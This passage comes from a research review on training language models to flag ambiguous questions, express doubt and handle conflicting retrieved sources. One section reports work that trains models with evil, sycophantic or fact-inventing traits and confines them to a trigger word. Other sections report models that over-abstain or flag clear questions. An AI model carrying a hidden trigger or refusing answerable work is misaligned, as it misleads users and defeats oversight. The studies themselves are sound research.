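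If a model can't detect ambiguity at all, its best strategy depends on the overall mix of training questions. Saparina and Lapata used two datasets. Ambiguous questions make up 11% of the training questions in Abg-CoQA, which consists of conversations about a passage of text, and 30% in Ambrosia, which consists of requests to a database. On both, a model with poor detection would score highest by never listing more than one answer. Saparina and Lapata repeated the ambiguous examples until they outnumbered the clear ones by three to one. The table shows the effect on Qwen3 4B, a small open model. "All found" is the share of ambiguous questions for which the model gave every accepted answer, and "precision" is the share of its answers to clear questions that were right.

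| Method | Abg-CoQA, all found | Abg-CoQA, precision | Ambrosia, all found | Ambrosia, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to list readings | 45.5% | 40.6% | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 20.3% | 70.6% | 58.8% | 74.7% |
| Double reward, original mix | 15.5% | 82.1% | 9.2% | 81.7% |
| Double reward, three to one | 61.0% | 40.7% | 74.1% | 74.7% |

On Ambrosia, the new mix raised the share of ambiguous requests that the model answered fully by 65 points and lowered precision on clear requests by only 7, so the model must have learned to tell the two apart. On Abg-CoQA, the share rose by 46 points, but precision fell by 41. The model still found the right answer to 91% of the clear questions there, but it typically added one or two unnecessary answers. It seems to have become more willing to give several answers rather than better at recognizing ambiguity.

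Saparina and Lapata explain the effect of the mix differently. They argue that clear examples are easier, so without rebalancing, these examples dominate what the model learns. Both explanations may be right. Saparina and Lapata also defend the extra readings on Abg-CoQA, arguing that in risky settings an unnecessary reading does less harm than silently choosing the wrong one.

The reward may explain part of the difference between the datasets. A program can run a database query and check whether the result is exactly right, whereas the reward for conversations depended on how many words an answer shared with the accepted one.

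Saparina and Lapata gave GPT-5.4 the same instructions to list readings. It found all the accepted answers for 8.4% of Ambrosia's ambiguous requests at its lowest reasoning setting and 16.0% at its highest, far below the trained 4B model. The 4B model had the advantage of training on other requests from the same dataset. On AmbiQT, a different set of ambiguous database requests, the 4B model found all the answers 49.1% of the time, against 38.2% for a prompted Qwen3 model with almost sixty times as many parameters. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 9.1% on AmbiQT.

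Some of these results favour the detection view. With ordinary instructions that didn't mention ambiguity, the untrained Qwen3 4B never produced a clarifying question or acknowledged a second reading. Sampling ten answers to each ambiguous Ambrosia request never produced the full set of accepted answers, and a direct instruction to list readings produced it only 3.8% of the time. If the model had been detecting the other readings but not reporting them, the instruction should have helped more. The training seems to have improved detection as well as reporting, although the results also depend on the model's ability to write a correct query for each reading.

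Like the labels of Zhang, Knox and Choi, this reward depends on what the model knows, because the model gets no reward for a reading if its answer to that reading is wrong. When Saparina and Lapata tried the method on AmbigQA without supporting documents, F1 on ambiguous questions reached only 13.6, compared with 6.3 for prompting. They note that a model could list every valid reading in this setting and still score badly because it lacks the facts. A developer who wants the model to mention a film even when it doesn't know the cast would have to reward the reading separately from the answer.

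Annotators judged that about 90% of the listed readings fitted the answers beside them, though the model sometimes repeated a reading in new words or offered only "The question is ambiguous". Saparina and Lapata also tried turning the readings into a clarifying question for a simulated user. The share of requests for which the model found every answer fell from 61.0% to 55.3% on Abg-CoQA and from 74.1% to 63.4% on Ambrosia, because each added step introduced new errors. This suggests that lists are easier for models to get right than clarifying questions. The paper leaves it to future user studies to test whether people prefer lists.

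### Rewarding doubt about the answer

Several other methods train a model to admit that its answer may be wrong. They are designed for cases where the model lacks knowledge, but they might also affect how it handles ambiguous questions, since a model that picks one reading may be wrong about what the user wants.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, change the right-or-wrong grading that Kalai and colleagues criticise. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability *c*, answering earns *c* − λ(1 − *c*) on average. This is more than zero when

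$$c > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 1, answering improves the model's expected score when it is more than 50% confident, and with λ = 10 when it is more than 91% confident. With λ = 0, the usual grading, guessing always improves the expected score.

Telling a model that wrong answers are penalized has little effect. Mohamadi and colleagues warned 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of the questions and still got more than 10% wrong.

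Training worked better. On hard mathematics problems, Qwen3.5 4B gave 11.4% wrong answers after training with a penalty of λ = 0 and 2.75% with λ = 10. But the λ = 10 model abstained on 34% of the problems, and about three quarters of those abstentions replaced correct answers. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a correct answer does good. The penalty can also be too high for a model to learn from. On logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with λ = 20 ended up abstaining every time.

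Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give an answer together with a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$R = \text{correct} - (q - \text{correct})^2$$

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81, and a wrong one at 30% loses only 0.09. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the best confidence to state is exactly *p*, and the average reward is then *p*². Since *p*² grows with *p*, the model also does best by giving its most probable answer. It gains nothing by offering a certain mistake at zero confidence, which would be a perfect score under a reward for calibration alone.

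Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions that each came with eight paragraphs of evidence, sometimes with the relevant paragraphs removed. After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 37 percentage points. With the new reward, the gap was 3 points and accuracy was nearly the same. On six other datasets, the gaps were 46 and 21 points respectively. They describe some of their test material as "ambiguous evidence", but that evidence is incomplete or distracting rather than consistent with more than one answer.

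Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, train models to hedge without using a reward. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, samples ten answers to each question and measures what share of them agree with, or at least don't contradict, a given answer. It then adds a matching hedge to that answer, such as "likely" for 55–70% or "somewhat doubtful" for 30–40%, and fine-tunes the model on the hedged answers. On a scale where 0.5 means the hedges are unrelated to this agreement and 1 means they match it perfectly, fine-tuning raised OLMo 2 13B's score from 0.52 to 0.78, though accuracy dropped slightly. Asking the model to express uncertainty, without fine-tuning, achieved only 0.58.

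To see what these methods would encourage a model to say about Annie, suppose it has learned about all three films and assigns equal probability to the user meaning each one, and a grader accepts only one actress.

- Reinforced Hesitation with λ = 1 would favour "I don't know", because the chance of matching the stored answer is below 50%.
- The calibration reward would favour "Aileen Quinn" with a confidence of 33%.
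- Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, if the ten samples split evenly and the judge treats different names as contradictory, would produce something like "It is somewhat doubtful that Aileen Quinn played Annie."

None of these replies mentions that there are three films. The first omits information the model has, and the last expresses doubt about a true statement. If the grader accepted any of the three actresses, the first two methods would give the model no incentive to express doubt.

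A model's answers may also show no uncertainty even when the question is ambiguous. *Why Don't You Know?* found that models tend to settle on one reading when context is missing and then answer consistently. If all ten sampled answers are "Aileen Quinn", Faithful Uncertainty Tuning will train the model to present that answer as certain.

Training a model to express doubt could still help indirectly, if a model that learns to examine its confidence also starts to notice other readings. None of the three papers reports testing this in its main experiments. Such a test would need little new material, because Eikema and colleagues already evaluated their models on Natural Questions, and AmbigQA labels many of those questions as ambiguous and supplies precise rewrites. Researchers could compare the trained model's replies to each ambiguous question and to its rewrites, and count how many mention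 another reading instead of just sounding less sure.

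## Whether trained flagging carries over to new domains

Developers can't collect examples of ambiguity in every subject users bring up, so training a model to flag ambiguity is far more useful if the effect spreads to subjects outside the training data. Checking whether it spreads is also the best available way to test the "one trait" view against the "separate habits" view.

### What would count as transfer

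Suppose a developer trains a model to ask for clarification when a question about a financial table is ambiguous, then tests it on flight-booking requests. Before the training, the model flagged 10% of ambiguous booking requests and 5% of clear ones. The table gives three invented results for the test.

| Ambiguous bookings flagged after training | Clear bookings flagged after training | What the result would suggest |
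|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | One trait, which the model applies with judgement |
| 60% | 55% | A general readiness to ask |
| 10% | 5% | A habit tied to financial tables |

Only the result in which the model flags 60% of ambiguous bookings and 5% of clear ones would count as transfer of flagging. A model that also flags 55% of clear bookings has a lower threshold for flagging everywhere, but is no better at distinguishing which requests need a flag.

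To test whether flagging carries over, researchers need ambiguous and clear requests from the new domain, flagging rates from before the training, and a model they haven't retrained on that domain. Earlier results don't meet all these requirements. Kim and colleagues tested APA on five held-out datasets, but these all contain short factual questions, like APA's training data. The ambiguity probes that worked across datasets may have relied on added detail.

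### From financial tables to trivia

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on PACIFIC, a set of conversations about financial tables and text in which about 16% of the questions are ambiguous. For example, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward when the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. In training, the model could ask up to three clarifying questions before answering, and GPT-4o played a user who knew which year was meant.

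The method, CIGAsk, rewards the model for a correct final answer, for useful clarifying questions, and for asking at the right time. It measures usefulness by "counterfactual information gain":

$$\text{gain} = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid \text{conversation with the user's reply}) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid \text{conversation without it})$$

Here y\* is the correct answer and P_ref is the probability that a frozen reference model assigns to it. If "Which year?" gets a reply that raises this probability from 20% to 80%, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39, which adds 0.42 to the reward after weighting. If the model asks "Could you provide more context?" and the user repeats the original question, the gain is close to zero. With the frozen reference model, the trained model asked for clarification on 87.3% of ambiguous questions, compared with only 23.3% when the model in training scored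 its own clarifying questions.

The reward for timing uses the dataset's ambiguity labels. When a question is ambiguous, the model gets 0.3 for asking about it and −0.3 for answering directly. When a question is clear, the model gets −0.3 for asking and 0 for answering directly. If a question has probability *p* of being ambiguous, asking earns 0.3(2*p* − 1) on average and answering earns −0.3*p*, so this part of the reward favours asking whenever *p* is above one third. The cutoff would be one half if direct answers to clear questions also earned 0.3, so leaving out that bonus makes the model readier to ask.

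Li and colleagues also trained versions without some of these rewards. The table shows how often each version asked for clarification on new PACIFIC questions.

| Rewards used besides the final answer | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain and timing | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Timing only | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Information gain only | 17.1% | 3.6% |
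| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The model asks questions mostly because of the timing reward, while the information gain mainly makes those questions more useful. The model therefore learned when to ask largely from human labels on financial questions, so it is uncertain whether it would ask at the right times in other domains.

Li and colleagues gave the trained model 500 questions each from TriviaQA and NQ Open, a set of questions from Natural Questions, with no documents to consult. It asked for clarification on 5.6% of the TriviaQA questions and 9.4% of the NQ Open ones. When it had to answer directly, it was about as accurate as the original model. They describe its behaviour as "conservative and targeted".

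The TriviaQA rate may well be appropriate, since most of those questions are clear. The NQ Open rate looks much too low, and is lower than the rate at which the model asked about *clear* questions on financial tables. AmbigQA also draws on Natural Questions, and 57.5% of the questions in Su and Cardie's sample of it were ambiguous. At that rate, about 288 of the 500 NQ Open questions would be ambiguous, but the model asked about only 47 questions, so it flagged at most 16% of the ambiguous ones. Even if half of the labelled ambiguities are too trivial to mention, the figure is at most a third.

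The few clarifying questions that the paper quotes are mostly reasonable. The model responded to "who won oscar for best director this month" with a question about which year the user meant, and to a question about a television series with one about which episode. But the year is also often missing from questions about financial tables, so the model may have learned to request years more than to detect ambiguity.

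It is unclear whether the training made the model ask for clarification more often on the trivia questions, because there is no figure for the original model. On the financial questions, when a prompt let the original Qwen2.5 7B choose whether to ask, it asked about 32.9% of the ambiguous ones and 41.0% of the clear ones. If it was as indiscriminate on trivia, CIGAsk made it ask less often there.

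Li and colleagues also say that CIGAsk "transfers" to conversations about text passages and to AmbigQA's questions, but they retrained the model on each dataset. Their results show that the training method works on several kinds of question, but don't show whether a model trained on one kind would ask for clarification on another. They also trained a version of Gemma 2 9B that asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous financial questions and 3.1% of clear ones. That model separates the two much better, so it would be a better candidate for a transfer test.

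### From shops to airlines

Two studies tested transfer in agents that serve customers. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used tau-bench, a benchmark in which an agent uses a company's software to carry out a simulated customer's request. They added a smaller model, the "clarifier", which checks the result each time the agent uses the software and decides whether to ask the customer a question. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter clarifier on 500 retail conversations and tested it on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

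The reward resembles CIGAsk's information gain, but it measures the customer's whole goal instead of a single answer. It equals the change in the average log-probability per token of a description of that goal. In one retail exchange, asking for the payment method raised the average from −3.26 to −2.62, for a reward of about 0.65. Asking the customer to confirm what they had already said gave a reward of −0.05. Staying silent earns zero, so the clarifier does best to ask only when it expects to learn something.

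In early trials, the clarifier relied on vague questions, such as whether there was anything to add, because the simulated customer was so cooperative that it responded by revealing the next part of its goal. Deng and colleagues therefore trained the clarifier with a stricter customer that answers only specific questions. The table shows the results with Qwen3 8B as the agent.

| Clarifier | Retail tasks completed | Airline tasks completed | Questions per task |
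|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a judge model's ratings of its questions | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |

Training on information gain helped at least as much in the airline tasks as in retail. With four other agents added, the average improvement over having no clarifier was 1.4 points in retail and 5.4 points in airline. But there are only 50 airline tasks, so 5.4 points is fewer than three tasks. The clarifier trained on a judge's ratings did as well in retail as the one trained on information gain, but much worse in airline. This suggests that results in the training domain are a poor guide to transfer, though the airline gap between the two clarifiers is also fewer than five tasks.

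When the customer stated the full request at the start, Qwen3 8B completed only 20% of retail tasks and 16% of airline tasks. Unclear requests were therefore not the main reason the agent failed, and even perfect questions could have helped only a little. Task success is also an indirect measure of flagging. The drop from 4.2 questions to 1.3 shows that the trained clarifier was more selective, but the study didn't sort the requests into ambiguous and clear ones, so it can't show whether the clarifier dropped the right questions.

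Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, report a larger effect across a wider gap between domains. They distinguish two ways for an agent to pursue information that the user hasn't mentioned. In one example, a customer wants to change the boots in an order to size 8 and gives only a name and ZIP code. Looking up the account is "horizontal" proactivity, because the request already points to it. Finding the order and then the size-8 boots is "vertical", because each search depends on the result of the one before. An untrained agent asked this customer for an email address and order number 16 times and never changed the boots.

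Researchers trained Qwen3 8B on factual questions that take several searches to answer. At a given step in a search, they sampled eight possible next questions, continued the search from each, and used DPO to favour those that led to the required evidence sooner. Asking the same number of questions as before training, the model found 89.5% of the required evidence on the dataset with the longest chains of searches, up from 78.3%. On two other datasets, the share rose by 7.0 and 5.0 points.

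Without further training, the model raised the share of retail service tasks completed from 13% to 34% under one version of the prompt and from 12% to 32% under another, while asking 1.3 to 1.4 fewer questions per conversation. In airline service, the success rate rose by 6.9 and 6.4 points. The samples are again small, with 25 retail tasks and 17 airline tasks, but under each retail prompt the agent did better on ten tasks and worse on none.

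This is good evidence that a model can carry a skill at finding missing information into a new domain, but that skill is different from flagging. The questions in training were search queries, not questions to a user, and a successful agent finds the missing information itself. That is often better when a company's records contain the missing detail, but no record shows which film a user has in mind. Levy and colleagues also found that the model learned what to ask more readily than when to stop. On development questions from the dataset with the longest chains, it stopped only 42.7% of the time once it had all the evidence. The rest of the time it kept asking when nothing was missing, which is the same mistake as a false flag.

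### Flags that spread to clear questions

*It Depends* tested a behavior closer to flagging and found that it transferred much more widely, even to questions that needed no flag. In its conversations, a few sentences mention things such as a helicopter, an owl and a drum, and the user then asks "Why can it fly?" The question is ambiguous because both the helicopter and the owl can fly. If only the helicopter and the drum appear, the question is clear to anyone who knows that drums don't fly.

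The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on 1,388 pairs of replies in English, French, Arabic, Russian and Chinese. Apart from 30 general examples of clarification, all the training questions were about flying. The test questions were about other properties, such as being sweet, loud or made of wood. Before training, the model gave a plain answer to 92% of ambiguous questions. Afterwards, it gave a plain answer to 4%, asked for clarification on 60%, and used conditional wording such as "if you meant the owl" on 36%.

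The effect also carried over to another type of ambiguity, words with several meanings. When asked to define such a word, the original model mentioned more than one meaning or otherwise acknowledged the ambiguity 15% of the time in French and 7% in Russian. After training, those rates rose to 98% and nearly 100%. In English, the original model already did so 97% of the time. When users asked for simple language, the English rate fell slightly after training, from 64% to 61%.

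These results support the one-trait view less strongly than they appear to. Every word in the definition test was ambiguous, so the test couldn't show whether the model would also flag unambiguous words. On the clear questions, the trained model's replies shifted markedly towards clarification and conditional wording in all five languages. Its official score on those questions barely changed, because the study counted every clarifying question as correct, whether or not it was needed.

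This may have happened because the training data had almost no examples in which the preferred reply was a plain answer naming one thing. Only nine of the 1,388 pairs came from clear questions, and in one of those the preferred reply was conditional. The paper recommends adding more clear questions to the training data.

*A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) supports that advice and suggests that the choice of clear questions matters. Its dataset has 1,071 ambiguous queries, 2,000 obviously clear ones and 821 "deceptive" ones that only look ambiguous. For example, "When are the services of this division available?" is clear if the user has already said that they work in the Northeast division. Removing the deceptive queries from the training data sharply lowered accuracy on borderline queries. People also find deceptive queries harder. When two of the researchers independently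 labelled 80 queries, they disagreed on four, all deceptive. The training data covered all four of the study's subject areas, so its main results don't test transfer to a new one.

CIGAsk and *It Depends* err in opposite directions, and their training data may partly explain this. About 84% of CIGAsk's training questions were clear, and the model lost reward for asking about them. That can't be the whole explanation, because CIGAsk still asked about a quarter of the clear financial questions. Another difference is where the competing readings appear. In *It Depends*, both the helicopter and the owl appear in the conversation, just as both years appear in a financial table. When a trivia question comes without documents, a model has to recall the other possible answers itself to see that the question is ambiguous.

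### Evidence from character training

If flagging ambiguity is part of a model's character, as the persona selection view implies, then the three studies described here offer indirect evidence about how far trained flagging might carry over to new domains. Each trained character traits other than openness about ambiguity.

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on replies showing one of three traits: evil, sycophancy, or a habit of confidently inventing facts, which they call "hallucinatory". The replies answered ordinary questions about health, careers or car maintenance. Models trained in one domain also showed the trait in the others, though evil was expressed more weakly than the other two. Fine-tuning on incorrect advice without an evil character produced almost no malicious behaviour, so the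 evil models had learned more than how to give bad answers.

The hallucinatory trait is the closest to smoothing over ambiguity, since both leave the user unaware of how uncertain an answer is. Its spread suggests that a model can learn to conceal uncertainty as a general habit. But the hard part of flagging is learning when to do it, and the study couldn't test whether a model learns when a behaviour is appropriate, because the training replies consistently showed the trait.

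Su and colleagues also showed that training can confine a trait to prompts that contain a trigger. They trained models on 500 examples in which a rare word or phrase preceded the question and the reply showed the trait, and 500 in which there was no trigger and the reply was normal. The trained models expressed the trait strongly when the trigger was present and hardly at all when it was absent. A financial table could have become an unintended trigger of this kind for CIGAsk, though nobody has tested that.

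In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to adopt each of 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic and loving ones. They wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements for each persona. They used DPO to favour replies from a larger model that was given the constitution, then fine-tuned each model on 12,000 texts in which it described itself or talked to a copy of itself.

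To see how far the change spread, researchers told each model to choose one of two randomly selected traits and adopt it without saying which, then had a judge model identify the choice. Repeating this with about 150 traits gave a ranking of each model's preferences. Training raised the intended traits in the rankings and lowered opposing ones that the constitution didn't mention. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. The models also largely kept their trained personas when told to drop any role-play.

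A short persona description can change many related traits at once. If flagging ambiguity is one of those traits, two of the personas Maiya and colleagues trained should affect it: a "candid" assistant that tells hard truths and an "impulsive" one that jumps to conclusions. They didn't test how either handles ambiguous questions, but they released the trained models, so others could run that test without more training.

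Risk aversion is a better comparison than sarcasm or evil, because it can be excessive as well as insufficient. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wanted models to value an amount of money *x* at

$$u(x) = -e^{-0.01x}$$

with *x* in dollars. An agent with these preferences values a coin flip for $100 at about $38, so it would rather have a certain $40. It values a 75% chance of $600 at about $138, so it should take that gamble over a certain $5. An agent that always chose certainty would get the first choice right and the second wrong, just as a model that always flags ambiguity handles only the ambiguous requests well.

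They described this preference in a constitution and trained four Qwen and Gemma models to behave as if they had read it. The training used open-ended decisions in 16 areas, including personal finance and charity, but no menus of options with numerical probabilities. The preference still carried over to such menus and, in the Gemma models, to decisions about computing time. It carried over more weakly to decisions about saving lives and other people's money.

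The tests also included formats that no model had trained on, such as decisions made through a software tool or described with words like "likely". The best-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for versions trained on menus of options. For the Gemma models, training on menus worked as well or better. The effect of the training method on how well the preference carried over to new formats therefore depended on the model.

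The preference was sometimes stronger than intended. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question testing whether it would accept a favourable gamble. All four models also came to favour immediate rewards more, which nobody had trained them to do. Training a model to flag ambiguity might similarly make it hesitate over clear requests or change traits that seem unrelated.

Dhoot and colleagues found that statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better on all four models than rules for particular situations. By analogy, describing a model as someone who tells people when a question has several answers might work better than giving it a rule for each kind of ambiguity.

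### One trait or separate habits

*It Depends* provides the strongest support for the view that flagging is one trait. Training a model on questions about flying also changed how it handled other properties and even the definitions of words, which we would not expect if flagging were a set of separate habits. This result is more plausible given the character studies, which found that other dispositions also spread well beyond their training data.

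CIGAsk is the main evidence against the one-trait view. A model that asked about most ambiguous questions on financial tables apparently left most of those on NQ Open unflagged. A defender of the one-trait view could say that the model was adjusting to context, as a person might ask a client which year they mean but answer a pub quiz question straight away. Researchers would then need to show that the model leaves ambiguity unflagged mainly where a wrong guess does little harm, and the reported rates don't separate those cases from the rest.

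Models may have a general readiness to flag ambiguity but learn separately, in each domain, what deserves a flag. This would explain why the model in *It Depends* flagged ambiguity in new settings and also flagged clear questions. This explanation fits CIGAsk less well, because a general readiness to ask should have produced more questions about trivia, including needless ones. The two studies also differ in their models, training methods and tests, so comparing them can't settle the question.

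The evidence is also mostly about requests that can be read in several ways. None of these studies tested whether training a model to ask what a user means also makes it more likely to report that two sources disagree, as it should if flagging is a single trait.

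## What happens when the model answers from retrieved documents

A model that answers from retrieved documents must routinely deal with sources that disagree. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches the web or a private collection, puts the passages it finds into the model's prompt and instructs the model to answer from them. Chatbots with a search mode work this way. The model then has to judge how the passages relate to one another as well as what the request means.

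### How documents change the task

Retrieved documents sometimes settle an ambiguity. If a cinema's assistant has files on only the 2014 film of *Annie*, it can reasonably answer "Who played Annie?" with one name. Web results are less conclusive than they seem, because five passages about the 1982 film show only that people write about it, and the user may have meant another version.

Documents can also reveal an ambiguity that the user didn't see. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example query "When did Toyota first come?" The snippets from Google gave dates including 1933, 1937 and 1955, which look contradictory. The full articles showed that the dates belonged to different events in Toyota's history, such as the first car releases. A user who doesn't know about these events has no reason to say which one they mean.

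A model that has read the retrieved passages could ask a more precise question than one that asks before searching. In *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026), models asked one clarifying question before the search, and a simulated user answered only if its hidden intent covered what the model asked about. Depending on the model, 60–70% of the questions got no usable information. A common example was asking which region the user meant.

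Outright contradictions are common too. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2025) found that Google Search returned conflicting passages for as many as 25% of unambiguous questions. In *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References*, Yuan, Kong and colleagues (2026) found explicit contradictions among the passages for 57.2% of 1,814 real questions, with an average of nine or ten passages per question. The studies used different questions, so neither figure is a rate for web search in general.

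The right reply depends on why the retrieved passages disagree. Suppose a user asks when Michael Jordan was born, and one passage gives 1963 while another gives 1956. The first is about the basketball player and the second is about a professor with the same name. Both are correct, so the model should give both years and say whose they are, or ask which man the user means.

If the two passages give 1963 and 1998 and both are about the basketball player, the second passage is wrong and the model should answer 1963. Reporting that sources differ would be a false flag, because it would make a settled fact look disputed.

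To tell these cases apart, the model first has to check whether the passages describe the same person. If they do, it has to look for evidence of which one to trust, such as a more recent date or agreement with other sources. It should report the disagreement as unresolved only if it finds none, as with two equally reliable reports that give different death tolls for an earthquake.

### Ambiguity and misinformation together

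The Michael Jordan example comes from Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, who built a dataset, RAMDocs, that mixes the two problems. It has 500 questions about names that several people or things share. Each question comes with:

- one to three valid answers, each backed by one to three documents
- up to two documents in which the researchers replaced the correct answer with a plausible false one
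- up to two irrelevant or low-quality documents

The average question has 2.2 valid answers and 5.5 documents. A reply counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and none of the planted false ones.

MADAM-RAG gives each document to a separate copy of the model, which answers from that document alone. Another call to the model, the aggregator, summarizes all the answers and gives reasons. The copies then receive the summary and may defend or change their answers, for up to three rounds or until no answer changes. The copy given the document about the professor can keep its answer of 1956 even if four others answer 1963, while the copy given the false document should fail to defend 1998.

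Wang and colleagues compared this method with two others. One puts all the documents into a single prompt. The other, an earlier method called Astute RAG, groups the passages and the model's own knowledge by whether they agree, then answers from the most reliable group. Their tests used RAMDocs, part of FaithEval, where documents conflict but only one answer is right, and AmbigDocs, where several answers are right.

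| Model | Method | One right answer (FaithEval) | Several right answers (AmbigDocs) | Mixed (RAMDocs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Single prompt | 27.3% | 54.2% | 32.6% |
| | Astute RAG | 37.1% | 46.8% | 31.8% |
| | MADAM-RAG | 43.1% | 58.2% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Single prompt | 38.5% | 41.2% | 20.6% |
| | Astute RAG | 44.6% | 39.8% | 20.8% |
| | MADAM-RAG | 57.7% | 52.7% | 26.4% |
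| GPT-4o mini | Single prompt | 21.0% | 51.5% | 25.0% |
| | Astute RAG | 34.0% | 15.0% | 13.0% |
| | MADAM-RAG | 38.5% | 63.0% | 28.0% |

Astute RAG did better than the single prompt for every model when only one answer was right, but worse for every model when several were. A method that chooses one answer will reject other correct ones, such as those about a second person named Michael Jordan. MADAM-RAG did best throughout, but it led the single prompt by only 2 to 6 points on the mixed questions and still failed on about two thirds of them or more.

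Without any documents, the three models gave every valid answer to at most 4.3% of the AmbigDocs questions. Adding documents therefore made complete lists far more common, although Su and Cardie found that it made clarifying questions rarer. Both results make sense if documents mainly supply material for an answer. The comparison doesn't show that the models became more inclined to flag ambiguity, because without documents a model may have lacked information about the second person.

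The scoring also doesn't directly test whether a model flags ambiguity. A reply that gives 1963 and 1956 can still count as correct even if it doesn't explain that the years belong to different men. If the documents cover only the professor, the target answer is 1956 alone, so a model gets no credit for warning that the name is shared.

Wang and colleagues also varied how many documents supported each answer. They took 200 questions with two valid answers, kept one document for the first answer and increased the number for the second from one to three. The share of fully correct replies fell by up to 8% with the single prompt, because the model increasingly left out the answer with less support. When they instead added up to three documents that promoted a false answer, scores fell by 46% with both the single prompt and Astute RAG. Repetition swayed the models in both experiments, even though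 the number of pages about the basketball player doesn't show which man the user meant.

The aggregator in MADAM-RAG made replies more precise but tended to omit a few valid answers. Wang and colleagues accept this because they consider a false answer more harmful than a missing one, though a user who wanted one of the omitted answers might disagree.

### Matching the reply to the type of conflict

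Real search results contain fewer planted falsehoods and more kinds of disagreement. Cattan and colleagues collected 458 queries from existing datasets, ran them through Google Search, and had annotators sort the results into five types. They also specified how a model should respond to each type.

| Type | Queries | Example | Expected reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | When did the Titanic set sail? | One direct answer, with no doubt or alternatives |
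| Complementary information | 115 | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | The partial answers combined, not framed as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | A neutral summary of the disagreement |
| Outdated information | 62 | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | The latest answer, with older figures optional |
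| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | The correct answer only |

About half of the queries, those with complementary information or conflicting opinions, need something like a flag. The rest need a plain answer, even though many of their sources differ. The expected replies don't include clarifying questions because the researchers wanted one approach that would work for every type. Annotators found only five cases of misinformation, probably because search engines rank unreliable pages lower. Benchmarks that plant false documents therefore test for a problem that may be uncommon in top results, at least for questions like these.

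The *Prison Break* query shows how a reply can contain the right answer and still fail. Season 5 premiered on 4 April 2017, but one source listed its release date as 30 May, the date of the finale. One model wrote that the season premiered on 4 April and "was released" on 30 May, reconciling the two sources when it should have ignored the one with the wrong date.

Cattan and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B, Qwen2.5 72B, GPT-4o and three versions of Gemini, using a judge model to assess whether each reply suited the query's conflict type. The judge agreed with people 89% of the time. With an ordinary prompt, the models responded appropriately to 64% of queries on average. The average rose to 71% when they classified the conflict and answered in a single reply, 74% when they did so in two separate steps, and 89% when they were given the correct type.

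Models often misclassified the queries, which explains why supplying the correct type helped so much more. The best model identified the right type for 65% of queries, while always guessing "no conflict" would be right for 35%. For most types of query, then, models write a suitable reply if they are given the type of disagreement, and the main obstacle is identifying it.

Disputed questions are an exception, as the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning show.

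| Type of query | Ordinary prompt | Classify, then answer | Correct type supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

By default, Gemini handled about a third of the disputes properly. In a sample of its failures, it typically gave only one viewpoint or strongly favoured one of several. When it classified the conflict first, its success rate doubled without any new facts, so it could already recognise many of the disputes it was smoothing over. This resembles Su and Cardie's finding about unclear requests and supports the reward view more than the detection view.

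With the instruction, Gemini gave a suitably direct answer slightly less often when the sources agreed (74.7% of those queries, down from 78.4%). Its usual mistake was to express doubt or mention several possible answers.

### Counting claims with evidence on both sides

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure how a longer text handles conflicting documents. Earlier metrics count a claim as supported if any document backs it, even when another document contradicts it. ConflictScore looks for these contradictions in three steps:

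1. A model splits the text into short factual claims.
2. It compares each claim with each document separately, and labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. A document that backs only part of a claim counts as supporting it.
3. A claim is "conflicting" if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The count score is the share of claims that are conflicting. The ratio score is the average, over all claims, of

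$$\frac{\text{contradicting documents}}{\text{supporting documents} + \text{contradicting documents}}$$

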